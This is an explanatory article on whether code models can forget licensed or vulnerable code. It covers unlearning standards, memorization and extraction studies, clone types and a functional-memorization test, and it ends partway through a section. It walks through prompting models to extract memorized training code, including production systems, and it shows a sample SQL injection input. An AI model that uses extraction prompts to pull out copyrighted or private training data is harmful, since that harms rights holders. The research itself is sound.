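# Can code models forget licensed or vulnerable code without losing programming competence?

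## Code models, licences and the meanings of forgetting

A code model is a language model trained on source code to write or complete programs. Programmers use code models to finish lines in an editor and, increasingly, to carry out whole tasks. Most of the training data comes from public repositories, online folders where programmers publish their projects. Some of that code carries licence conditions, some contains known security flaws, and code models sometimes reproduce both kinds. A developer who wants to stop this can remove the code before training, change the model afterwards or block the output, at some risk to the model's programming ability. There is also no settled definition of success, because a programmer or a model can completely rewrite a program without changing what it does.

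### How a code model learns

A code model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as `return`, a bracket or part of a variable name. Its basic task in training is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, write the probability of a file as a product of such predictions:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

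The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the negative logarithm of this product. It is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that came next. After each batch of code, the training program slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, to make the true tokens a little more probable. To write code, a computer uses the model to pick a likely next token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories, filtered them, and trained an early code model, OpenAI's Codex, on the 159 GB that remained.

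Suppose that one such repository holds this invented function, which a delivery company wrote:

```python
def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):
    fees = {"Leeds": 2.40, "Hull": 3.15, "York": 1.85}
    base = 0.35 * weight_kg
    return base + fees[city]
```

A model could predict much of this without having seen the file, because thousands of other functions end with `return` and look something up by city. Chu and colleagues tested five code models on code from outside their training data. Given the true text up to each point, the models predicted between 41% and 54% of the next tokens correctly. General knowledge of Python doesn't help predict the number 3.15 after `"Hull"`, so training can lower the loss at that point only by changing the weights to make that number more likely in this context. Researchers call it verbatim memorization when a model reproduces training code word for word,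 or nearly so. Under Chu and colleagues' strict definition, a string is memorized if it is the model's most likely continuation of the text that preceded it in training.

The weights hold no separate entry for the fee table. Training on the file changes a vast number of weights slightly, and training on millions of other files changes the same weights again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a record and delete it. A developer can delete the file from the training data in the same way, but not from the model. The sure way to remove the file's influence is to delete the file from the data and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model.

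The model may still hold a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model has memorized a work when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work, and that the model is then itself a copy under US copyright law. On their account, memorization happens during training. The copy may later be output through extraction, where a user intends to obtain it, or regurgitation, where it appears regardless of the user's intent. They take no position on whether such copies infringe.

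### Licences and what copyright covers

An open-source licence is a standing permission to copy and change a program, with conditions. Permissive licences set few conditions. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, for example, lets anyone use, modify and sell the software, even in closed products, provided that all copies or substantial portions include the copyright and permission notices. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, also restrict the terms of redistribution. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that anyone may redistribute a copyleft program or code derived from it, but only on unchanged terms. A company that distributes a product built on GPL code must therefore give its users the same freedoms.

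The delivery company published its function under the GPL. If a code model reproduces the function for a programmer at another firm without the notice or licence, the programmer may paste it into a closed product without knowing that it has licence terms. MIT code raises a milder form of the same problem, since the MIT licence also requires the notice to be kept. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, looked at the training data of several popular code models of the time and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude copyleft code.

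Licence conditions apply only where copyright does, and copyright covers the expression in a program, not its ideas or function. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however a work describes it. The congressional report printed beside it applies this rule to software, treating the programmer's expression as copyrightable but not the processes or methods embodied in the program. The European Union's software directive, on EUR-Lex, makes the same distinction, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) that copyright does not protect a program's functionality.

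So the delivery company can object to a copy of its four lines, but it can hardly claim copyright in the method of adding a charge by weight to a charge by city. Some cases fall in between. Expression covers more than the exact characters, so someone who copies a long program and renames the variables has still copied its expression. The table of fees is also hard to classify, because it consists partly of facts about prices and partly of the company's own selection. The company may care more about its prices than about how its code is written, but copyright was not designed to protect that commercial interest.

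### A vulnerability and a type of flaw

Security raises a parallel difficulty about what exactly a model should forget. Here is the second invented example, a line that builds a database query by joining strings:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

If a visitor types an ordinary name, the database returns that customer's orders. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the visitor gets everybody's orders. The standard remedy is a prepared statement, in which the programmer defines the command first and sends the name separately as plain data.

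MITRE, the organisation behind the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can occur in many products, from a vulnerability, a specific instance in a specific product. A vulnerability can receive a number in another catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Joining strings into a query falls under SQL injection, the weakness catalogued in MITRE's *CWE-89*. One such vulnerability, CVE-2008-4094, affected the database layer of the web framework Ruby on Rails through two of its query options, according to the reference page *SQL Injection*.

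A developer can list the vulnerable lines behind a CVE number and try to make a model forget them. No such list exists for CWE-89 (SQL injection), because its instances are spread across countless files, with different table names and in different languages. Even a model that had forgotten every known instance could still join strings into a query, because joining strings is ordinary programming. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that removal works on discrete pieces of training data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned from many of them.

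### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Developers who say a model has forgotten code may mean that the code was never in its training data, that the model behaves like one trained without it, or that the model no longer outputs it.

The claim that code was never in the data is about the model's history. A developer makes it true by data filtering, which removes code before the model learns from it, and checks it by searching the dataset. Filtering doesn't guarantee that the model will never output similar code. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. The chance is often greater for code, since some short routines have only one or two natural forms. The filter might also miss a copy of the fee table in another repository.

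The comparison with a model trained without the code is the classical standard for unlearning, the practice of changing a trained model's weights to reduce the influence of chosen data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out formally. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the code whose influence has to go. What remains is the retain set, R. Training has random elements, so each dataset yields a spread of possible models and not a single one. Unlearning succeeds if

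Dist(unlearned models, models trained on R) ≤ τ

where Dist is a chosen measure of the difference between two such spreads, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is a tolerance. A model trained on R alone, or the nearest available stand-in, serves as the reference model.

If the fee table also appears in a file outside the forget set, the reference model may reproduce it, and under this standard a correctly unlearned model should then do so too. Unlearning must also remove any general skill that the model learned from the forget set and that the reference model lacks. The unlearned model should not score as low as possible on the forgotten code, because a model that never saw the function would still predict `return` correctly.

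Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard. They concede that few can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison, and they accept substitutes if researchers say what each one approximates. The substitutes in use are imperfect. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) used earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before the training stage that contained the target code. But some of that code had already appeared in the earlier stage, so the comparison measures only the effect of the later exposure.

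The last meaning concerns only the model's output. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) aim to make the model's outputs as distant as possible from the forget set, which need not be an exact part of the training data. They do this by changing the weights. Another approach, called suppression, leaves the weights as they are and blocks or alters the output. Suppression may be enough for a firm that worries only about customers receiving GPL code, and Yoon and colleagues agree that it is often sufficient, but it does not remove the copy that Cooper and Grimmelmann locate in the model itself.

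### How the fee function passes one test and fails another

To decide whether a model still outputs a piece of code, researchers need a measure of likeness, and the usual one is BLEU. It compares short sequences of tokens:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single tokens in the model's output that also occur in the original, p₂ the share of two-token sequences, and so on up to four, while b is a penalty for output shorter than the original. Identical texts score 1, and Meeus and colleagues treat 0.75 and above as near-verbatim. BLEU is sensitive to small edits in short texts. For example, the last line of the fee function, `return base + fees[city]`, has seven tokens. Renaming `base` to `start` lowers the four shares to 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and BLEU to 0.64.

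Now suppose that a developer has applied some method to make a model forget the function. A tester supplies the first line as a prompt, and the model continues:

```python
def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):
    if city == "Leeds":
        zone = 2.40
    elif city == "Hull":
        zone = 3.15
    elif city == "York":
        zone = 1.85
    else:
        raise KeyError(city)
    return zone + weight_kg * 0.35
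```

The body of this version shares no sequence of three Python tokens with the original body, so its BLEU score is zero. If forgetting means that the model no longer outputs the licensed text, the developer has succeeded. But the two functions are functionally equivalent, because they return the same fee for every city and weight, and the same error for an unknown city. A reference model trained without the file could have written a similar chain of conditions, but it would have had to make up the prices. The file therefore still influences the model's output, and by the reference-model standard the model has not forgotten the function.

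Meeus and colleagues found a real case much like this one. They gave OLMo-3-32B, an open model, the opening of a function from its training data that contained hard-coded logic. The model's continuation had a BLEU score of only 0.26 against the original. They then had an AI coding agent run the original and the continuation on a range of inputs, and the results matched on 80% of them, compared with none for the reference model's continuation.

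A model can also fall below the reference standard, matching the forget set less closely than a model never trained on it would. *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested a suppression method on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 300 Python examples as the forget set and 8,280 as the retain set. On one of the paper's two code collections, the original model's BLEU on the forget set was 0.48, and a reference model trained only on the retain set scored 0.09. Suppression lowered the score to 0.004, which is an excellent result for a developer who wants the text gone from the output but is well below the reference model's score.

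### Measuring the ability that remains

A model that outputs only blank lines reproduces no licensed code, so a score on the forget set means little without a score for utility, the programming ability left after the intervention. In Shan and colleagues' comparison, one of the rival methods also reduced BLEU on the same forget set to 0.004, but the resulting model solved no problems on either of two programming benchmarks.

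Both benchmarks extend older ones that are used throughout this field. HumanEval consists of 164 Python tasks, each with a function signature, an English description and a set of tests. According to *AutoTest* (2024), each task has 7.7 tests on average, and people wrote the tasks by hand because GitHub, which supplies much training data, already contains solutions to many existing problems. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a larger collection of simple tasks. Shan and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests and contain 164 and 378 problems respectively.

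The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes every test. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes the more general pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. Because the tests run the code, pass@1 gives full credit to a correct program however it is written, while BLEU gives credit only for text that matches a reference. The benchmarks are also small. On HumanEval, one problem changes the score by 0.6 percentage points, so a reported loss of about one point amounts to two problems.

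## How often models reproduce licensed code word for word

In most tests of verbatim memorization, researchers split a passage of training code into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and compare its continuation with the suffix. For example, to test whether a model has memorized the delivery company's fee function, a researcher can enter the first line and check whether the model writes the other three. Researchers normally use greedy decoding, which selects the most probable token at every step, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

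Such a test needs a copy of the training file, which a programmer at another firm would not have. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of memorization. Discoverable memorization is what a model completes when prompted with the true prefix from its training data. Extractable memorization is what someone can obtain without that data, for instance by making an ordinary request or by prompting with only the start-of-text marker. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) calls a passage extractable if the model completes it from its true prefix, so readers have to check which prompt produced any figure for "extractable" code.

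### Scoring one token at a time

An exact-match test is all or nothing. Memorization accuracy, one of the scores that Chu and colleagues use, gives partial credit:

memorization accuracy = correct next-token predictions / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage. The model makes only N − 1 predictions because the first token has nothing before it. The worked example is a 12-token comment, "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." Given `This`, the model predicts `program`, but the next token is `file`. Given `This file`, it correctly predicts `is`. Each prediction uses the true preceding text, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. The model also predicts `part`, `of`, `by`, `the` and `team` correctly. It predicts `PyGithub` instead of `EasyBuild`, a full stop instead of `created`, `VSC` instead of `HPC`, and a comma instead of the final full stop.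 Six of the 11 predictions are correct, and 6/11 = 0.5455.

The model missed both names, which are the hardest tokens to predict without having seen the file, and its correct predictions were common English words. Its score is barely above the 41% to 54% that Chu and colleagues' models reached on code they had never seen. Memorization accuracy is strong evidence only near the top of its range, and Chu and colleagues used samples that scored about 0.9 or higher in their experiments. They also use a stricter score, extraction likelihood, for which the model continues the text from each point without correction. It measures the share of three-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the original. The same comment scores only 0.1091 on this measure.

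### Two early experiments

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, tested whether CodeParrot, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, would reproduce code from the roughly 5 million Python files it was trained on. They prompted it 20,000 times with only the opening marker and let it write up to 512 tokens each time. Using a clone detector, a program that finds duplicated code, they found 40,125 different stretches of at least six lines that were identical in the output and the training files.

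Much of the reproduced text was boilerplate. In a sample of 381 snippets, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements, the lines near the top of a file that load other software. These snippets came from empty prompts, which tend to produce the beginnings of files. Yang and colleagues also prompted the model with function definitions from files outside its training data, which is closer to how programmers work, and got more working code. Method calls appeared in 60 of 381 snippets, up from 25, and error handling in 32, up from 9. One function that CodeParrot reproduced verbatim came from a project under the Apache licence, which requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep its notices.

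In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) tested discoverable memorization and reported a figure of 47%, which is easy to misread because it covers only spans that a smaller model had already reproduced. They cut random 150-token spans from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub. They gave the first 100 tokens of each span to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a mid-sized code model, and kept the span only if the model produced the last 50. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining spans at random and made the task harder by prompting a range of models with only the middle 50 tokens. CodeGen-Mono-16B, the largest model in the same family, completed 471 of the 1,000 exactly.

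The 47% is a share of only those passages that many people had copied and that a smaller model from the same family had already reproduced. The experiment doesn't estimate how much of its whole training data CodeGen-Mono-16B can reproduce, and that share is presumably far lower. The sample is more useful for comparing models, since all of them were tested on the same passages.

### Size, repetition and further training

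Larger models completed more of the passages. Within the CodeGen-Mono family, the rate rose from 10% for the smallest model, with 350 million weights, to 30%, 38% and 47% for the models with about 2, 6 and 16 billion. The rate also depended on prompt length. The 2-billion model completed 30% of the passages when given 50 tokens, but all 1,000 when given 100.

The models also reproduced tables of data more often than program logic. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the passages by content and found 679 that were mainly program logic and 135 that were dictionaries or other tables of data. CodeGen-Mono-16B completed 69% of the tables and 44% of the logic. The gap was wider for the smallest model, which completed 38% of the tables and 6% of the logic. The delivery company's list of cities and fees is such a dictionary, so even a model that memorizes little code would be relatively likely to retain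 it.

Repetition in the training data strongly affects how often models reproduce code. Yang and colleagues compared how often each memorized snippet occurred in the training data with how often CodeParrot produced it, and found a rank correlation of 0.80. Salerno and colleagues could control repetition more closely because they did some of the training themselves. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, an open code model, by training it further on 20,000 Java files from copyleft projects, a category its developers had excluded. After three passes through these files, the smallest of the model's three versions, with 3 billion weights, completed 5% of the passages that occurred once in them, 24% of those that occurred twice, 45% of those that occurred three times and 63% of those that occurred more often. Results like these are the main argument for deduplication, the removal of repeated code before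 training.

The model could already complete 26% of the most repeated passages before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of that 63%. In a sample of passages with three copies each, Salerno and colleagues found that the original model could complete 120 of 917, and 107 of those 120 were licence texts. The model had evidently learned the standard wording from other files.

Fine-tuning also made code from the original training data harder to extract. When prompted with 100 tokens from passages that occurred more than three times in that data, the largest StarCoder2 model completed 45.5% of them before fine-tuning and 15.5% afterwards. With 250 tokens, the fine-tuned model completed 23.5%, so some passages that seemed forgotten could still be extracted with a longer prompt. In the smallest model, the completion rate fell from 69% to 6% for licence texts, but only from 76% to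 19% for tables of data. Ordinary further training therefore causes a kind of forgetting, but nobody chooses what the model forgets, and it also memorizes some of the new data.

### Rates for licensed code

These experiments count all memorized text, including notices that programmers want people to copy. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looks specifically at licensed functions. It starts from a principle in copyright law that a court can infer copying without direct evidence that the alleged copier had access to a work, if the similarity is so striking that it rules out independent creation. This principle suits models whose training data is secret, but applying it requires a way to tell striking similarity from coincidence.

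To find one, Xu and colleagues took 10,000 functions on which the model WizardCoder had trained and 10,000 that it had never seen. They prompted it with everything above the body of each function: the comments at the top of the file, the imports, the function's first line and its description. WizardCoder's output was generally closer to the original for the functions from its training data. But it occasionally wrote the body of an unseen function perfectly, so textual similarity alone could not prove copying. They therefore combined four conditions:

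- The original body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

Twenty-four of the training functions met all four conditions, and none of the unseen ones did. In a second round with fresh samples and an additional model, 33 outputs met them, again all from training code. Five developers and three lawyers then examined the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation for 32 pairs.

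The benchmark contains 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that state their licence at the top. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on it, and even the best-performing ones produced strikingly similar code for 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions (roughly 37 to 84). They then asked the model for the licence of each function it had reproduced. Most models gave no licence information for copyleft code, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to name the right licence. Xu and colleagues consider the failure to provide the licence the real problem, rather than the reuse.

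These rates could be too low or too high. The standard is strict enough to miss apparent copies. One WizardCoder output scored 0.88 for similarity to a 27-line function but failed the test because the function had few branches and the two versions shared no comments. The benchmark also uses widely reused files, which models memorize best, so ordinary licensed files would probably give lower rates.

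In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) took 7,347 Java methods (functions defined inside a class) from popular copyleft projects. They asked ChatGPT, using the model gpt-4-turbo, to write five versions of each method from its first line and description. They compared the results with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores superficial changes, and treated a similarity above 0.7 as suspicious. At least one of the five versions exceeded this threshold for 3.35% of the methods, and the average similarity of the five exceeded it for 1.48%.

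The figures rose to 19.50% and 9.73% when the prompt also contained the rest of the class. Colombo and colleagues conclude that a programmer who accepts one piece of copyleft code becomes more likely to receive the next. That may be right, but the rest of the class also shows the model which names, data structures and helper methods the author used, and a capable model could write something very close to the missing method from those alone. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Colombo and colleagues had no comparison group of unseen functions to expose this effect, so the higher figures probably mix recall with inference. Some of the matches are also not word for word, because JPlag ignores superficial changes.

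### Production models in 2026

All of these percentages come from models released in 2024 or earlier, many of them open models that anyone can download and run. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) warns against applying results from open models directly to commercial services, whose developers add safeguards against verbatim copyrighted text, both in the model and in the software around it. These safeguards are incomplete, as the same study reports extracting near-verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel.

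For code, evidence from 2026 comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the repair that the model writes. The human repair, known as the reference patch, is public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same, because the tests often rejected correct solutions and because models had been trained on the answers.

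OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three production models for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced reference patches or exact details of the task descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about the web framework Django and wrote the exact two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines that another patch had removed, along with the comment above them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a patch, including its line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

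Some of these examples are more convincing than others. The Django fix stops if a username or password is missing, and a good programmer might write the same two lines from the bug report. But nobody could work out Gemini's line numbers from an identification number. GPT-5 also had the answers while it was asking the questions, so it could have leaked them, although a second model checked the clearest cases for leaks. OpenAI published no rate, so the results show that production models can recall public code verbatim, but not how often they do so in normal use.

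They also make utility harder to measure. In one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later development. If a developer made a model forget Django's code, the model could lose points on problems like this one without becoming a worse programmer. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete reference patch, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

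### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Prompt | What counted as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Opening marker only | Six or more identical lines | About 57% of CodeParrot's outputs |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 50 tokens of preselected, duplicated code | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 47% (CodeGen-Mono-16B) |
| Salerno and colleagues | 100 tokens of duplicated code | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 45.5% (StarCoder2-15B) |
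| Xu and colleagues | Everything above the body of a widely reused function | The four conditions for striking similarity | 0.88% to 2.01% (top models) |
| Colombo and colleagues | First line and description of a method | JPlag similarity above 0.7 in any of five versions | 3.35% (gpt-4-turbo) |
| Colombo and colleagues | The same, plus the rest of the class | The same | 19.50% (gpt-4-turbo) |

Differences in method probably explain more of the spread in the table than differences in the models' size and age. Yang and colleagues' 57% is far above the low figures for function bodies largely because they counted licence notices and imports. The two other high figures come from tests that used duplicated code and took the prompt from the middle of the passage.

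Length thresholds also affect which copies are counted. If a model reproduced the four-line fee function character for character, the copy would be too short to meet Yang and colleagues' six-line minimum or Xu and colleagues' ten-line minimum. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also catch many short routines that different programmers write identically by chance.

Similar experiments can produce very different rates. *CodeIPPrompt*, an earlier benchmark that also used function signatures and comments from licensed projects as prompts, found reproduction of licensed code in every model tested. Colombo and colleagues cite it for a rate above 50% on GPT-4 models, about 15 times their own 3.35%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample and the similarity measure used.

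Copying should be less common in everyday use than in these benchmarks, which prompt models with the openings of known functions, because programmers mostly ask for something new. Even a low rate can produce many copies when many people use a tool. Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than 1.2 million developers had used GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant. If each of them accepted ten functions a day and one function in 100,000 was a copy of licensed code, an individual developer would receive a copy about once in 27 years, but all the developers together would receive about 120 a day.

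### Tracing code to its origin

Programmers who suspect that a generated function was copied can search for its source, and *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents a GitHub Copilot extension that automates the search. The extension sends the generated code to a language model with web access and asks for pages that contain related code. It then compares the code on those pages with the generated version, using a clone detector, a measure of textual similarity, or both, and discards pages that score below a chosen threshold. For the remaining pages, it looks up the licence in the GitHub project's records or licence file, or applies the website's general terms, such as the Creative Commons licence that covers code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

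Bifolco and colleagues tested the tool on 201 programming tasks. Before filtering, the search returned 541 links, of which the researchers judged only 43 highly relevant. The tool found a licence for 44% of the links, and most of those licences were correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence terms. After the clone detector filtered the links at a threshold of 0.5, about 90% of those that remained were relevant, and at 0.8 all of them were. The researchers could not measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody has a list of the true sources of generated code.

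A matching page may not be the code's origin, because the code on it may have been copied from elsewhere or generated with a model, and the licence shown there could then be the wrong one. Commercial scanning services compare code with large collections of open-source software instead of searching the web. In the OpenChain Project's webinar on licence compliance, *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025), Oscar Goñi described using one of these services, SCANOSS, to look for similarities between model output and open-source code. Both web searches and scanning services rely on textual similarity, so they might find a verbatim copy of the fee function but would probably miss the rewritten version.

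## When a model reproduces the logic but not the text

Researchers who study duplicated code use the word "clone" for both verbatim and rewritten copies. Chanchal Roy and James Cordy's 2007 survey distinguishes four types, and small changes to the delivery company's function produce an example of each.

A Type I clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments:

```python
def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):
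    # flat charge for each city
    fees = {"Leeds": 2.40,
            "Hull": 3.15,
            "York": 1.85}
    base = 0.35 * weight_kg
    return base + fees[city]
```

A Type II clone has different names as well:

```python
def shipping_cost(town, kilos):
    rates = {"Leeds": 2.40, "Hull": 3.15, "York": 1.85}
    start = 0.35 * kilos
    return start + rates[town]
```

In a Type III clone, someone has also changed some of the statements. This one has a new rule for parcels that weigh nothing, and it rounds the result:

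```python
def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):
    fees = {"Leeds": 2.40, "Hull": 3.15, "York": 1.85}
    if weight_kg <= 0:
        return 0.0
    base = 0.35 * weight_kg
    return round(base + fees[city], 2)
```

A Type IV clone does the same job with different code. This one counts in pence and searches a list:

```python
def delivery_fee(city, weight_kg):
    for name, pence in [("York", 185), ("Hull", 315), ("Leeds", 240)]:
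        if name == city:
            return (pence + 35 * weight_kg) / 100
    raise KeyError(city)
```

Types I to III describe how close the text is, while Type IV describes behaviour, so a clone can closely resemble the original and still behave differently. The Type III clone looks far more like the original than the Type IV clone does, but it returns a fee of zero for an empty parcel to Leeds, where the original returns 2.40. The Type IV clone returns the same fees as the original, to within a rounding error far smaller than a penny.

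### Three conditions for functional memorization

Researchers had already noticed the same problem in prose. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) separates verbatim copying from paraphrase and from "idea memorization", where the output condenses or expands a training passage. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. A tester can run two programs and compare the results, but has to use judgement to decide whether two passages of prose express the same idea.

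Meeus and colleagues, at Meta and Imperial College London, built a definition on this in June 2026. They compare a target model, which trained on a function, with a reference model that didn't. Call the original function x, the target's version x_T and the reference's version x_R. The target has functionally memorized x if all three of these hold:

- SIM_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8, so the target's version behaves like the original.
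- SIM_text(x, x_T) < 0.75, so it isn't a near-verbatim copy.
- SIM_func(x, x_R) < 0.8, so the reference model did not manage the same thing.

SIM_text is the BLEU score. SIM_func is the share of N test inputs on which two functions do the same:

SIM_func(x, x*) = (1/N) × Σ 1[Exec(x, I_k) = Exec(x*, I_k)]

Here x* is either model's version, I_k is the k-th input, and the bracket is 1 if the two executions match and 0 otherwise. Exec covers everything an outside observer could notice: the returned value, any error, printed text, files written, changes to the function's arguments, and calls to other software. An input also includes whatever the function reads from its environment, such as a settings file.

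### One case by hand

Suppose that a model trained on the fee function receives its first line. It writes the chain of `if` and `elif` conditions shown earlier, except that for an unknown city it returns 0.0 instead of raising an error. A tester tries ten parcels:

| Parcels | Original | Model's version | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds: 0, 1 and 10 kg | 2.40, 2.75, 5.90 | 2.40, 2.75, 5.90 | 3 of 3 |
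| Hull: 1 and 4 kg | 3.50, 4.55 | 3.50, 4.55 | 2 of 2 |
| York: 1, 2.5 and 20 kg | 2.20, 2.725, 8.85 | 2.20, 2.725, 8.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Bath: 1 kg | error | 0.0 | 0 of 1 |
| "leeds", without the capital: 1 kg | error | 0.0 | 0 of 1 |

Eight of the ten match, so SIM_func is 0.8, which exactly meets the threshold. The model's version still has a BLEU score of zero. Given the same first line, the reference model writes a function with made-up prices for London, Manchester and Birmingham that returns 0.0 for everywhere else. That function is wrong on all ten parcels. All three conditions hold, so the original function counts as functionally memorized.

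The model narrowly fails the test. If the tester had replaced one of the York parcels with a second parcel to Bath, the score would have been 0.7 and the model would have passed, even though it had reproduced the same price list.

The example is based on the OLMo-3-32B continuation mentioned earlier. The original function sets sales commission in Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, with four rates for each city. It raises an error for an unknown city, while OLMo's version returns 0.0. Meeus and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 partly to tolerate such differences. Their reference model, by contrast, wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

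### Running thousands of real functions

Meeus and colleagues tested four open models: OLMo-3 at 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, StarCoder at 15 billion, and CrystalCoder at 7 billion. Each reference model was an earlier version of the target, taken before a late stage of training, and the functions came from that stage's training data. StarCoder's reference, for example, was StarCoderBase, which became StarCoder after about two further passes through 35 billion tokens of Python.

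The study kept only functions of 10 to 50 lines that seemed worth protecting. It used a small language model to judge whether each function revealed the internal logic of a real product, such as a pricing formula or a fraud rule, with instructions to reject textbook algorithms and coursework. Between 7% and 10% of the functions passed, so the rates that follow apply only to this selected minority of code. The study used 5,000 functions from most of its collections.

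The models received the first line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the function's description, which they could simply have followed. Without it, they had to get the behaviour from somewhere else.

Running the models' versions is difficult because real functions depend on other files, databases and web services. When the researchers tried to run the Python functions from one collection in isolation, they got a usable test for 2.2% of them. Set-up code written by a language model, with one chance to correct it, raised this to 12.8%. They therefore assigned an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to each function. The agent installed missing packages, built stand-ins for outside services, and designed ten inputs from the original function alone, with instructions not to look at the models' versions first. A test counted only if the original ran on at least eight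 inputs, produced at least two different outcomes, and executed at least 80% of its lines. The agents produced tests that met these criteria for about 90% of functions in most collections and 80% in Rust, taking two to five minutes per function.

### What the study found

OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorized between 1.0% and 3.4% of the selected functions, depending on the collection. The rate was highest in C and Rust and about half as high in Java and Go. The smaller OLMo model ranged from 0.7% to 2.8%, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder from 0.3% to 0.5%. StarCoder and CrystalCoder are also worse at programming, and a model that seldom writes working code can seldom reproduce a function's behaviour, so their low rates don't show that they retained less.

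Near-verbatim copying affected 0.3% to 1.0% of functions, measured against the same reference models. In Python, OLMo-3-32B had memorized 65 functions nearly word for word and 210 functionally. The researchers later tried to train all 275 out of the model, which lost some utility as a result.

The two tests mostly found different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, the textual test missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Conversely, 66.9% of the textual matches were not functionally equivalent. Many of these shared only boilerplate or comments, but some were closer. In one case, the model reproduced a function that fetches book ratings from Goodreads, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced the original's secret access key with a variable name. A reader would call the result a copy, yet its execution score was zero because the replacement altered every request.

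A developer who checks only for exact copies could therefore misjudge a remedy. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives an example involving prose instead of code, using a method for suppressing exact reproduction in the model Pythia-2.8B. At a weak setting, exact copies became rarer, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text but not exact copies rose from 0.307 to 0.356. Part of that rise could be former exact copies that now differ by a word or two, and the paper treats its measure of meaning as only a proxy.

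### Many versions of the same idea

Models are more likely to copy text verbatim when it is repeated in their training data. Meeus and colleagues asked whether functional memorization also becomes more likely when code with the same meaning is repeated. They searched OLMo's late-stage training data for textual near-duplicates, which share many short token sequences with a function, and for semantic duplicates, which share few but have similar embeddings. An embedding model turns code into a list of numbers, so that code with a similar purpose gets similar numbers.

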